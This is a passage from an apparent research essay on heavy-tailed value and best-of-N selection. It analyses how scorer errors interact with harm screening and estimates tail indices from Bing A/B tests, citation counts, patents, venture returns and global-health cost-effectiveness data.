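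With Pareto errors (α = 2, minimum 1), the screening gets worse as the threshold rises. Harmful outputs make up 0.03% of those that pass a threshold of 2, 0.25% at 10, and 0.83% at 100. As the threshold keeps rising, their share approaches what it was before selection, because an error large enough to reach a very high threshold will usually be large enough to cover an extra 10 points.

Independence is hard to believe here, because the worst harms are often the ones the scorer doesn't measure. Chlorofluorocarbons became popular refrigerants in the 1930s because they were neither toxic nor flammable. No one was testing for damage to the ozone layer, and chemists recognized that danger only in 1974. If the score counts an output's benefits but not its harms, the error X equals the harm. Selecting for high scores then raises the average harm if powerful ideas tend to have both benefits and harms,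 and leaves it unchanged if the two are unrelated.

A scorer that checks for harm can still make errors that more sampling won't fix. Suppose 90% of outputs are beneficial and 10% harmful, and the sizes of both follow a power law with α = 2 and a minimum of 1. The scorer mistakes one harmful output in 20 for an equally large benefit and makes no other errors. About one in 180 of the outputs that pass any given threshold is then harmful. Raising the threshold doesn't change this fraction, but it makes the harms larger, because harms above a threshold t average 2t. Expected value still grows, so harder selection makes sense for a user who cares only about the average, but not for one who could not survive a large loss.

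If harms have a heavier tail than benefits, even the average value of the selected outputs eventually falls as the threshold rises. With a tail index of 1.5 for harms instead of 2, and everything else the same, harmful outputs make up 5% of those that pass a threshold of 100 and 36% of those that pass 10,000. Above a threshold of about 14,400, the expected value of the selected outputs is negative. The earlier guarantee for heavy-tailed value fails here because errors are no longer vanishingly rare compared with equally large benefits.

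A second check for harm would help if its mistakes were independent of the first scorer's. If it also misses one harmful output in 20 and rejects no good ones, the threshold at which expected value turns negative rises from 14,400 to about 5.8 million. If both checks miss the same harms, as they would have with the ozone layer, the threshold stays at 14,400.

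## Measuring the tail of true value: online experiments

We can't determine the shape of value's tail from arguments about where value comes from, so we need data. But measured values are V + X, true value plus error, and the error can create a heavy tail in the data or hide one.

Measured effects can look heavy-tailed even when every V is zero, because some tests are noisier than others. Suppose a company tests thousands of ideas and none of them has any effect. Nine-tenths of the tests have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a result) of 1, and the rest, which ran on fewer users, have a standard error of 5. About one test in 220 will then measure an effect larger than 10 in either direction. A normal distribution with the same variance would produce such a result once in 17 million tests.

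Now suppose that one idea in a thousand is worth 5, the rest are worth nothing, and every test has a standard error of 3. About one worthless idea in 21 will measure at least 5 by luck, so these lucky ideas will far outnumber the good ones.

Online experiments avoid much of this problem. In an A/B test, a website shows a change to a randomly chosen share of its users and compares them with the others. Randomization makes the measured difference right on average. Averaging over millions of users makes the remaining random error close to normally distributed, with a standard error that the company can calculate. There are also many tests to study, since Microsoft alone runs 100,000 a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

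### Ways to estimate a tail

The simplest tool is a log-log rank plot. We sort the observations from largest to smallest and plot the logarithm of each one's rank against the logarithm of its size. Under a power law, the points fall on a straight line with slope −α. But the line depends on a handful of the largest observations, and a lognormal can also look straight over a short range.

The Hill estimator uses the fact that, if X exceeds a threshold and follows a power law there, the logarithm of its ratio to the threshold is exponential with mean 1/α. So we take the k largest observations x₁, …, x_k, use the next largest as the threshold, and compute

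α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/x_{k+1}) + … + ln(x_k/x_{k+1})].

Its standard error is about α/√k, or 18% of α when k is 30. A larger k reduces the error but includes more ordinary observations, which may not follow the power law.

The Hill estimator always returns a positive α, even for data with a light tail. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution above a threshold, as the biologists in the previous section did, also allows for an exponential or bounded tail, but the estimate is less precise. With 30 observations from a power law with α = 2, the shape parameter κ is 0.5 and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.27, so the data may not rule out an exponential tail.

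All three methods describe the tail of the measured effects, errors included. To get at true value, we need a hierarchical model, which has one layer for value and one for error:

- The true effect Vᵢ of idea i comes from an unknown distribution G.
- The measured effect Uᵢ is normal with mean Vᵢ and a known standard error sᵢ.

We then choose the G that makes the whole archive of results most probable. The fit uses each test's own standard error, so an extreme result is stronger evidence for a heavy tail when it comes from a large test than from a small one.

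### Bing's experiments

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied the archive of experiments from Microsoft's search engine Bing in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), and described the data in detail in an earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018). They kept 1,505 experiments on search ranking and the user interface, then removed 39 with engineering or design problems, leaving 1,466. The average test ran for 11 days on 19.4 million users. The main measure was the success rate, the share of a user's queries that found what the user was looking for.

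Most of the ideas barely changed the success rate. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063%, and the middle half spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the largest gain was 1.525%. We calculate that this one experiment accounts for about 40% of the variance of all 1,466 results. Even small gains matter at Bing, where practitioners value a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

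The researchers used a Student t distribution for G, whose tail index equals its degrees of freedom. The table compares the fitted index with the slope of a log-log plot of the 30 largest measured effects, for the success rate and five other metrics.

| Metric | Log-log slope, measured effects | Fitted index, true effects | Standard deviation of measured effects | Average standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
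| Success rate | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.063% | 0.029% |
| Short-run metric 1 | 1.63 | 1.22 | 0.045% | 0.025% |
| Short-run metric 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.596% | 0.103% |
| Short-run metric 3 | 1.93 | 1.32 | 0.078% | 0.044% |
| Long-run metric 1 | 2.36 | 4.0 | 0.158% | 0.158% |
| Long-run metric 2 | 4.24 | 3.79 | 0.083% | 0.092% |

All four short-run metrics have a fitted index below 2, which implies infinite variance. (Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, its improvements are only effectively heavy-tailed.)

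*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, a practical guide by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), models the true effects of ideas with a t distribution with 1.309 degrees of freedom, a center of −0.0009% and a scale of 0.0030%, close to their benchmark estimates for Bing. Under this distribution, about one idea in 290 truly improves the metric by more than 0.1%, and one in 5,800 by more than 1%. Testing ten times as many ideas would make the largest true improvement among them nearly six times as large.

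The guide's figures also imply a standard deviation of about 0.029% for the measured effects, less than half the draft's, so the sample apparently changed between versions. The tail index moved only from 1.15 to 1.31. We should expect roughly this pattern if the variance is infinite, because a sample's standard deviation then depends on whether it includes one or two outliers.

### How much of a measured gain is real

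A company that sees a gain of 0.05% wants to know the expected true gain, E[V | U = u]. Plotted against u, this is the posterior mean curve. If the error is normal with standard error s, Tweedie's formula gives

E[V | U = u] = u + s² · (d/du) ln m(u),

where m(u) is the density of measured effects. The second term is the correction for luck. Where the density falls steeply, most results of size u are smaller true effects that got lucky, so the correction is large.

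If true effects are normal, the logarithm of m is a parabola whose slope grows in proportion to u, so the company should discount every result by the same percentage, apart from a small adjustment for the average idea. If they instead have a power-law tail, m(u) is roughly proportional to u^(−(α+1)) for large u, and the correction is about s²(α + 1)/u, which shrinks as the result gets more extreme.

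The next table uses the guide's t distribution and a standard error of 0.0224%, typical of a Bing test with 20 million users. The last column assumes normal true effects with roughly the same mean and variance as the data.

| Measured gain | In standard errors | Expected true gain, t distribution | Expected true gain, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022% | 1 | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.01% | 0.021% |
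| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.05% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.14% | 0.059% |

A result of 2.39 standard errors would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, but on average less than a fifth of the measured gain is real. When the measured gain is 50% larger, the expected true gain is five times as large, because the idea is much more likely to be one of the rare good ones. If the company assumed the wrong distribution, it would be too optimistic about ordinary results and far too pessimistic about its best ones.

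Azevedo and colleagues calculate that if adoption is free, Bing should adopt any idea that measures at least 0.47 standard errors above zero, a p-value of 32%. If adopting an idea costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. Increasing that cost fivefold, to 0.05%, raises the threshold only to 3.61. No fixed significance level is right for all three cases. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) likewise found the 5% significance rule far from optimal for experiments on Amazon's supply chain.

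### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with a fixed number of users can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. People using best-of-N face the same choice when they can't score every output carefully. Azevedo and colleagues proved that the better choice depends on whether the third moment of value, E[|V|³], is finite. For a power law, this moment is infinite when α is 3 or less.

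Their heuristic argument explains where the 3 comes from. Suppose the company adopts only ideas that measure at least five standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect is above seven standard errors. With n users per test, the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so the expected value from one test is roughly

∫ v · v^(−(α+1)) dv, taken from a constant times 1/√n upward,

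which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2). If k ideas share a fixed pool of users, n is proportional to 1/k, and the total value from all k tests is proportional to

k · k^(−(α−1)/2) = k^((3−α)/2).

This grows with k if α is below 3 and shrinks if α is above 3. The theorem requires that α is above 1 and that the average idea does harm, and it applies to small tests.

At Bing's estimated index of 1.15, this formula implies that testing 20% more ideas on the same users should raise the total gain by 18.4%. The researchers' full calculation gives 18.49%. They also estimate that a test on 1 million users captures 75% of the value of a test on 20 million. The extra 19 million users mostly help to show whether ideas with very small effects are good or bad.

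Bing could find the additional ideas among those it already discards. In some areas, about 20% of the ideas that engineers develop fail an offline screening by human evaluators and never reach an online test. In a preliminary analysis, the screening scores predicted online results poorly. If value is heavy-tailed, putting a cheap, inaccurate scorer before an accurate one can lose a lot of value, because it may discard the one idea whose value would have covered the cost of all the others.

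Bing can adopt every idea that works, whereas best-of-N keeps only one output. Suppose a user divides a fixed evaluation budget among N outputs, so that the standard error of each score grows like √N. The best true value grows like N^(1/α). If α is below 2, the best value grows faster than the errors, so the user should evaluate many outputs, each roughly. If α is between 2 and 3, the average value of the selected output still rises with N, but only because of rare, very valuable outputs that any one search is less and less likely to contain. The typical selected output gets closer to an average one as N grows. A user who runs one search should therefore require a heavier tail than a company that runs thousands before spreading the budget over many outputs.

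When tails are thin, very small tests are nearly worthless. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the case where true effects are normally distributed. In its example, a firm can test an idea in up to 1,000 business units. Ideas lower revenue by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and results from a single unit have a standard deviation of 30 points.

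A test on a few units can't overturn the expectation that the idea is bad, so by their formula a test on 40 units is worth about 400 times as much as a test on 4. (In the power-law heuristic with α = 1.3, ten times as many users would add only about 40%.) Each added unit is worth more than the last up to 18 units, and less after that. If testing all 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue, the best test uses 110 units. At 0.1% it uses 430, and at 5% the firm shouldn't test at all.

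### When the outlier is a mistake

People who run these experiments professionally tend to distrust large effects. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) cite Twyman's law: "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Their main example is a published test of two web pages that reported a 337% increase in conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted). The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors and the new one had 12 from 75. The three researchers had never seen a gain close to that size in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft.

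They calculate how often a significant improvement is false. If a share q of ideas have no benefit, and the test detects a real benefit with probability p (its power), that chance is

0.025q / (0.025q + p(1 − q)).

They put the power of this test at about 3%. At that power, 63% of significant results would be false positives even if a third of ideas work, which is the highest success rate they consider. With the standard power of 80%, the figure would be 6%.

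Replications support the warning. A marketing study had reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight replications of four popular design changes, all of which found much smaller effects than earlier tests had. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one in the opposite direction.

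Most of the apparent conflict with the advice from Bing to take outliers at face value disappears when we measure effects in standard errors. The 55% gain was only about 2.1 standard errors above zero, and luck alone produces a gap that wide in about one test in 27. Under the distribution fitted to Bing, only about one idea in 120,000 has a true gain above 10%, so a company that believed in Bing's heavy tail would shrink its estimate of the 55% gain to almost nothing. Bing's largest gain, 1.525%, was more than 15 standard errors above zero, even assuming its test was the least precise in the archive.

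The remaining possibility is a bug. The normal model of error covers bad luck in assigning users, but not a broken experiment. For example, if a site redirects users to the new page but shows them the old one directly, the new page loads more slowly and so looks worse than it is. The Wikimedia Foundation once measured a 15% fall from rounding the corners of a donation box. Its staff found this implausible and asked a statistician, who traced the result to a fault that had unbalanced the two groups.

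Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that a few such flukes could make normal effects look heavy-tailed, and removed every experiment that showed signs of a problem. But the slope of each log-log plot depends on only 30 experiments, 2% of the archive. Their last round of cleaning, done after all the automatic checks, removed another 39. If a similar number of bugs survived, they could account for much of the apparent tail.

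More analysis of the same data may not settle this. Dominic Coey and Tom Cunningham developed a method at Facebook that randomly splits each experiment into two smaller ones and uses the result of one to predict the result of the other. This separates true effects from luck without assuming any shape for G, but it doesn't separate them from bugs, because a bug that affects the whole experiment appears in both halves. A better check would be to rebuild the experiments with the 30 largest effects and run them again. If most of the effects reappeared at nearly full size, the case for a heavy tail at Bing would be much stronger.

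### Clicks today and value later

Bing's engineers consider the two long-run metrics, which measure how much people keep using the search engine, more important than the success rate. They rely on the success rate because a single test rarely changes the long-run metrics by a detectable amount. Kohavi and colleagues had the same problem. Even with a median of 2.4 million users per test, they couldn't measure effects on revenue or purchases within a practical time, so they used clicks and items added to shopping carts instead.

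The fitted tail indices for the long-run metrics are about 4, which would mean that small tests are a poor choice and very large searches gain much less. The researchers read this as a sign that long-run engagement is hard to change. A more cautious reading is that the data contain too little information to tell. The measured effects on the first long-run metric have a standard deviation of 0.158%, exactly the average standard error, and those on the second vary slightly less than the average standard error. Almost everything in these two columns could be noise. (The first does include one fall of 2.157%, at least 4.7 standard errors from zero, which is either a real disaster or a bug.)

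So the best evidence for a heavy tail is about a proxy for long-run value. An idea that makes users click sooner may not bring them back next month. If the largest short-run effects are only weakly linked to long-run value, the tail of long-run value could be much lighter than the tail of the success rate, and these archives can't rule that out.

### What the t distribution assumes

A Student t distribution has power-law tails whatever its parameters, although a large index makes it nearly normal. Fitting one to data therefore finds the best-fitting power law, and most of the 1,466 results that determine the fit are far from the tail. The distribution is also symmetric, so it makes large losses as common as equally large gains. The success-rate data don't look symmetric, since the largest measured loss was only 0.220%.

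One alternative, which Alex Deng used in 2015, assumes that some ideas do nothing and the rest have normally distributed effects. This model also implies that small measured gains are mostly luck and large ones mostly real, so that pattern alone can't establish a power law. The two models differ in what they predict for larger searches. Going from 1,466 ideas to 146,600 makes the best one about 1.7 times as good if 3% of ideas have normally distributed effects with mean zero and the rest do nothing, but about 34 times as good under a power law with an index of 1.309.

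The standard nonparametric fit, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution, puts all the probability on a finite number of points, at most one per experiment, so its tail is always bounded. Azevedo and colleagues chose the t distribution for this reason. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) instead estimates smooth densities of the measured effects at each level of noise and infers the distribution of true effects from them.

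Bing's heavy tail could also come from pooling many areas of the product, each with normal effects but some much more variable than others. If every idea's effect is normal but the variance differs from idea to idea in a particular way, the pooled effects follow a t distribution. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) argues that experiments often don't share the common distribution that standard methods assume. Azevedo and colleagues limited their data to fairly similar areas to reduce this problem.

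The source of the heavy tail may not matter to a company choosing among all its ideas. But it matters a lot for best-of-N on a single prompt, because a tail that comes from differences between tasks won't appear among outputs for the same task.

### eBay, Facebook and other archives

Azevedo and colleagues cite studies of experiments at Facebook and eBay as further evidence that the effects of innovations are fat-tailed. In the eBay study, David Goldberg and James Johndrow fitted a t distribution to the company's A/B tests from 2016. These studies make it less likely that the result is peculiar to Bing, but all three websites are large and established. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their Bing estimates to newer products or to fields such as antipoverty programs. An AI's research proposals presumably differ from Bing's experiments at least as much as those do.

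Other companies' results are public mainly as averages, which Kohavi and colleagues collected to show how small most effects are. At Bing, effects above 0.3% are rare. At Airbnb, 250 search experiments over a year and a half raised conversions by 6% in total, and the average successful one contributed 0.3%. Both findings are compatible with a heavy tail. Even the heavy-tailed t distribution in the guide puts only about one idea in 600 beyond 0.3% in either direction.

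The concentration of gains is more informative. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter post that quotes a later version of the Bing paper, reports that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. If effects were normal with mean zero, the top 2% would produce about 12% of the gains. The bugs that could distort the tail index would also inflate the 74.8% figure.

A review of 1,001 tests on Analytics Toolkit, a platform for smaller websites, found a median gain of 0.1% and an average of 2.1%. The gap suggests that a few large gains pull up the average. But six results like the 337% gain would be enough to produce it, and small websites run many tests of that kind. Without each test's standard error, we can't tell whether the tail comes from the ideas' true effects or from estimation error.

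A test that measures money may not have normal errors, even if the test is large. A few customers spend far more than the rest, and one of them can change the average for a whole group. If spending per customer follows a power law, then by the catastrophe principle the average over any fixed number of customers has a tail with the same index. The error is then heavy-tailed, and a model that assumes normal errors will attribute the outliers in the error to the ideas being tested.

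The usual defense relies on averages becoming normal in large enough samples. Jeunen (2025) points out in *𝑡-Testing the Waters* that it isn't straightforward to say how large is enough when outcomes are skewed. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) models the largest values separately in four eBay experiments, which changed whether the result looked statistically significant in two of them. Bing's success rate mostly avoids the problem because no user can score above 100%. Revenue is closer to what a company ultimately wants, but its errors are also the most likely to be mistaken for a heavy tail of value.

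## Citations, patents, company returns and aid programmes

An A/B test measures one small change to a working product. Research papers, inventions, companies and aid programs are closer to what a user might ask an AI to come up with, and researchers have measured all four on a large scale. But no one has randomized them, and the measures are only loosely related to true value.

### Citations

Citations are the easiest of the four to count. *How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) examined 783,339 papers published in 1981 and found that the number with x citations falls roughly like x^(−3) for large x. Papers in this literature usually give the exponent of the density, which is one more than the tail index α, so Redner's result means α = 2. The figures below are all tail indices.

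A lognormal seems to describe the citation counts of most papers better. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and fitted a single lognormal to all disciplines, with σ = 1.14. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) reports values of σ between 1 and 1.2 across journals, fields and institutions. The pattern is not quite universal, since Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, found quite a few fields that don't fit it.

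A lognormal with σ = 1.14 would give the top 1% of papers about 12% of all citations and the top 10% about 44%. Some collections are more concentrated. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), which covers 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference, the median paper has 2 citations and the top 1% (about ten papers) hold 27% of the total. In *StatCite* (2026), a dataset of statistics journals, the top 20% of articles hold about 80% of citations, compared with 62% under the lognormal. Pooling papers from different years can explain some of this concentration. The conference papers span eleven years, so the older ones have had much longer to collect citations, and *Science of science* (2022) points out that a distribution covering several years is a mixture of the yearly distributions.

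Researchers still dispute whether citations to the most-cited papers follow a power law. *Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) tested this on 2.2 million articles in 27 fields, counting citations over five years. The test rejected a power law in 13 fields, mostly because the top papers had fewer citations than a power law predicts. In the other 14, the exponent α was between 2.24 and 3.69, and the power law usually covered less than 1% of the field's papers. It fit at least as well as every alternative distribution only in physics and astronomy.

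The best evidence for a very heavy tail also comes from physics. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, studied 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. A power law with α = 2.15 fitted all but 0.045% of them, and did better than a lognormal. The remaining papers, fewer than 200, had even more citations than the power law predicted. But Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, studied 20 subjects in a single year and concluded that a pure power law is unsuitable for these data, even for estimating the slope of the tail.

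This evidence doesn't settle how heavy-tailed the value of papers is, because papers attract citations partly by being well known already, and because we don't know how value scales with citations. If a paper's value grows with the square of its citations, a tail index of 3 for citations becomes 1.5 for value, which would justify enormous searches. If value grows with the square root, the index becomes 6, which would not justify them.

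### Two curves that look alike

A lognormal can look like a power law on a log-log plot because its tail steepens very slowly. For a lognormal with σ = 1.14, the slope corresponds to an index of 2.3 at the level that one paper in 100 exceeds, 3.0 at one in 1,000, and 3.5 at one in 10,000. Fitting power laws to different stretches of this one lognormal could produce most of Brzezinski's range of indices.

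*Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) similarly fitted a power law to the part of a lognormal between 50 and 400 citations. The two curves coincided over a long stretch and separated clearly only at the last few points.

Those last points are also the least reliable, because there are so few of them. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman reanalyzed citations to papers from 1981 and found a power law with α = 2.16 above 160 citations. Only 3,455 of the 415,229 papers were in that range, and a lognormal fitted them equally well. Across these citations and 23 other datasets, including earthquakes, book sales and city sizes, they could rule out the lognormal in only one.

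Clauset and colleagues warn that even when a lognormal and a power law both fit the data, the choice between them matters a great deal for extrapolation, and extreme selection relies on extrapolation. The table uses the lognormal with σ = 1.14 and a power law that has the same height and slope at the one-in-100 level (α = 2.34). Values are multiples of the median.

| Level exceeded by | Lognormal | Power law |
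|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 34 | 38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69 | 102 |
| 1 in 1 million | 226 | 729 |
| 1 in 100 million | 600 | 5,200 |

For a user who draws 1,000 outputs, it hardly matters whether the lognormal or the power law is right. Going from 10,000 draws to a million multiplies the value of the best output by about 3.3 under the lognormal and 7.2 under the power law, so the case for the extra draws is much stronger under the power law. To know which gain to expect, the user needs a dataset that reaches well past the one-in-10,000 level.

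### Patents and start-ups

Inventions can be valued in money, which is a more natural unit. *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% in each dataset accounted for between 48% and 93% of its total returns.

We can't identify the curve from these shares either. A top-10% share of 48% could come from a lognormal with σ = 1.2 or a power law with α = 1.5, and a share of 93% could come from a lognormal with σ = 2.8 or a power law with α = 1.03. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (2003) asked the owners of German patents that had been kept in force for the full term what price they would have accepted for the patent, had they known how it would turn out. They compared several curves in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, and a lognormal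 fit the answers best. However, the answers are the owners' guesses and leave out the invention's value to everyone else.

*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) estimates the value of patents from share prices. It takes the movement in a company's share price just after the company receives a patent, estimates how much of that movement the patent caused, and multiplies by the company's market value. The median patent was worth about $3 million in 1982 dollars and the mean about $10 million. Because most of the price movement is noise, the method has to assume a distribution for the part caused by the patent. Multiplying by market value also means that some of the spread in patent values comes from differences in company size, which would not affect a single company choosing among its own ideas.

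Start-ups look at least as skewed. The investment firm Correlation Ventures counted the outcomes of 21,640 venture financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than the money invested, 4% returned more than ten times as much, and 0.4% returned more than fifty times as much. Between tenfold and fiftyfold returns, the last two shares correspond to a power law with α of about 1.4, a much heavier tail than the α of 2.5 that de Treville and colleagues assumed for venture deals.

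But a lognormal with σ = 1.7 passes through nearly the same points. It predicts that 4.3% of financings return more than ten times the investment, compared with 4.0% in the data. The top 1% of financings would account for about 27% of all money returned under the lognormal and about 35% under the power law. For the one-in-a-million start-up, the lognormal predicts a return of roughly 1,800 times the investment and the power law roughly 16,000 times.

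Returns also include a great deal of luck, which investors could not have selected for when they read the business plans.

### Aid programs

The main dataset for aid is the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), published in 2006. It estimates how many disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) different health interventions avert per dollar. One DALY is a year of life lost to early death, or a longer period lived with a disability, which is shorter the more severe the disability is.

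*The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) made the dataset well known. Its 108 interventions range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. If a donor funded all of them equally, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefit. Even among HIV and AIDS interventions, educating high-risk groups was estimated to be about 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. Ord noted that the true differences may be smaller, but that if the best interventions were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as cost-effective as the worst.

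Similar patterns appear elsewhere. In *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), 80,000 Hours collected every comparable dataset it could find. The table compares the average of the top 2.5% with the median and the mean, and gives the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of cost-effectiveness.

| Interventions | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean | SD of log₁₀ |
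|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (DCP2) | 52 | 11 | 0.96 |
| Health in poor countries (WHO, incremental costs) | 93 | 16 | 1.03 |
| Public health in the UK | 120 | 15 | 1.13 |
| US social policies with positive benefits | 68 | 16 | 0.7 |
| School education only | 21 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Criminal justice only | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Climate policies | 18 | 8 | 0.6 |

The top 2.5% of DCP2 is only about three interventions, so the first two columns are rough. The US figures leave out the 19% of social policies that did more harm than good. Those harms appeared to be heavy-tailed too, as Kokotajlo and Oprea would expect.

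### Effects and effects per dollar

In 2015 the philosopher William MacAskill, following Ord, told a conference on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) that the effectiveness of charitable programmes looks more like a fat-tailed power law than a bell curve. The economist Robin Hanson publicly objected that MacAskill had shown no data, while another speaker there, Eva Vivalt, had shown estimated effects that were close to normally distributed.

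Jeff Kaufman's *Effectiveness* (2015) replied that the two speakers had measured different things. Vivalt's data came from AidGrade, a collection of trials in international development, and gave each effect in standard deviations of whatever outcome the trial had studied. If people who received better stoves reported 0.51 standard deviations less chest pain, the stoves scored 0.51. This scale leaves out the cost and how much the outcome matters. As 80,000 Hours puts it, curing 20% of people of a cold would count the same as curing 20% of people of cancer.

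Costs can greatly change the shape of the distribution. Suppose effects are normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and costs are lognormal with σ = 1.5 and unrelated to effects. The top 1% of programs by effect have at least 1.7 times the median effect, but the top 1% by effect per dollar have more than 30 times the median effect per dollar. If costs rose in step with effects, dividing by cost would narrow the spread. 80,000 Hours found only a weak relationship between costs and effects, and in DCP2 dividing by cost did widen the spread.

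Kaufman also gave reasons to doubt that effect sizes are normally distributed. AidGrade averages studies with no common unit, so it combines a trial that pays families $10 to send a child to school with one that pays $100. Researchers may also avoid studying programs with small expected effects, because detecting them takes a large, expensive trial.

Kaufman's last argument was that cost-effectiveness is a product of many factors and should therefore be lognormal. As an earlier section showed, whether this follows depends on how many factors there are and how much each varies. The DCP2 data support the conclusion better than the theory does. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (21.5 and 47.7) would imply that about a third of the interventions are harmful, but none are.

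The lognormal may overstate the top values, however. Kaufman used one whose base-10 logarithm has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.93. The best of 108 draws from it would typically be about 750 DALYs per $1,000, while the best in the data is about 300. A shortfall that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is only a hint that the real tail is thinner. Kaufman also called the data "really limited".

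So Hanson's evidence didn't contradict MacAskill's claim, but it is more relevant to best-of-N than Kaufman's reply suggests. Effect per dollar is the right measure for a donor who can keep buying more of the best program. A laboratory that will carry out one proposal once gets that proposal's whole effect, minus its cost. A proposal that does a tiny amount of good for almost no money can have a very high effect per dollar and still be worth very little, so a heavy tail that comes from dividing by small costs doesn't help the laboratory.

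### How much of a good estimate to believe

All of these are estimates, and the best ones are probably inflated by luck. In *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, Neyman showed that luck can matter so much that a better trial result should lower our estimate of an intervention's quality. In his example, the quality of the interventions is standard normal and we don't know how noisy each trial was. He assumed that the trials' standard errors are lognormal, with a median of about 2 and σ = 0.7.

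A result of 2.8 is then the most convincing, with an expected quality of 0.57. Beyond that, expected quality falls, because a very high result is mostly evidence that the trial was very noisy. Picking the highest score would therefore be worse than picking the score closest to 2.8. Neyman's main practical advice was to work harder on reducing noise. In another of the post's examples, one group of interventions is better on average by one standard deviation, but its trials have three times the noise. The most promising intervention will still usually come from the other group.

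An earlier section reported the objection that quality is fat-tailed, so normal errors hardly matter, and Neyman's answer that errors may be fat-tailed too. Each is right over a different range of results. Suppose we keep Neyman's errors but let quality follow a power law with α = 2 and a minimum of 1. About one intervention in 100 then has a quality above 10, and about one trial in 110 has an error above 10, so a result somewhat above 10 is about as likely to come from luck as from quality. One intervention in 10,000 has a quality above 100, but fewer than one trial in 3 million has an error that large, so a result of 100 almost certainly comes from quality.

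That depends on the errors being lognormal and unrelated to quality. If the errors scale with the effect, as Neyman suggested they might, a result of 100 needs the same percentage discount as a result of 10.

The objection was about sampling error within a single trial, but the evidence from aid concerns a broader kind of error that looks more like Neyman's. 80,000 Hours reports Vivalt's finding that a new study typically differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100% of the effect. If earlier studies found an improvement of 0.5, the next one is as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 1 as inside it. Some of that variation comes from real differences between places rather than error, but a donor choosing a program for a new place faces both.

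Cost-effectiveness estimates add their own errors. DCP2 estimated that insecticide-treated bednets avert 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, estimates by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, implied about 6, 15 times lower. 80,000 Hours attributes most of the fall to errors in the original figure and the rest to other donors having already funded the best opportunities. Bednets were still among the best programs GiveWell knew of, so their ranking changed less than their estimated cost-effectiveness. But no one has scrutinized the median intervention in the same way, so we can't say how much of the gap between it and bednets was real.

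How much to discount estimates depends heavily on their quality. 80,000 Hours describes a correction by the researcher Greg Lewis. If the correlation between estimated and true cost-effectiveness is 0.9, the correction cuts the estimates for the best interventions by about half. If the correlation is 0.5, it cuts them by a factor of 50. 80,000 Hours itself guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in an area are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, rather than the 8 to 20 times in the data.

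We have reason to expect larger differences among interventions that are hard to measure, such as research and lobbying. According to Ord, eradicating smallpox cost about $1.5 billion and had saved more than 100 million lives by 2013. That is less than $15 a life, which is better than any intervention in DCP2. But a scorer has to judge interventions in advance, and the campaign's expected value was lower then because it could have failed.

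### From many people's work to one model's outputs

Pooling different tasks can make a tail heavier, as with the Bing experiments, and these datasets pool the work of many people on many questions. The rows for US social policy give a rough idea of how much. If cost-effectiveness is lognormal, the one-in-10,000 program is about 400 times as good as the median among all social policies, but about 72 times as good as the median among criminal-justice programs. A single prompt, such as a request for ways to reduce reoffending in one prison, covers an even narrower range than criminal-justice programs do.

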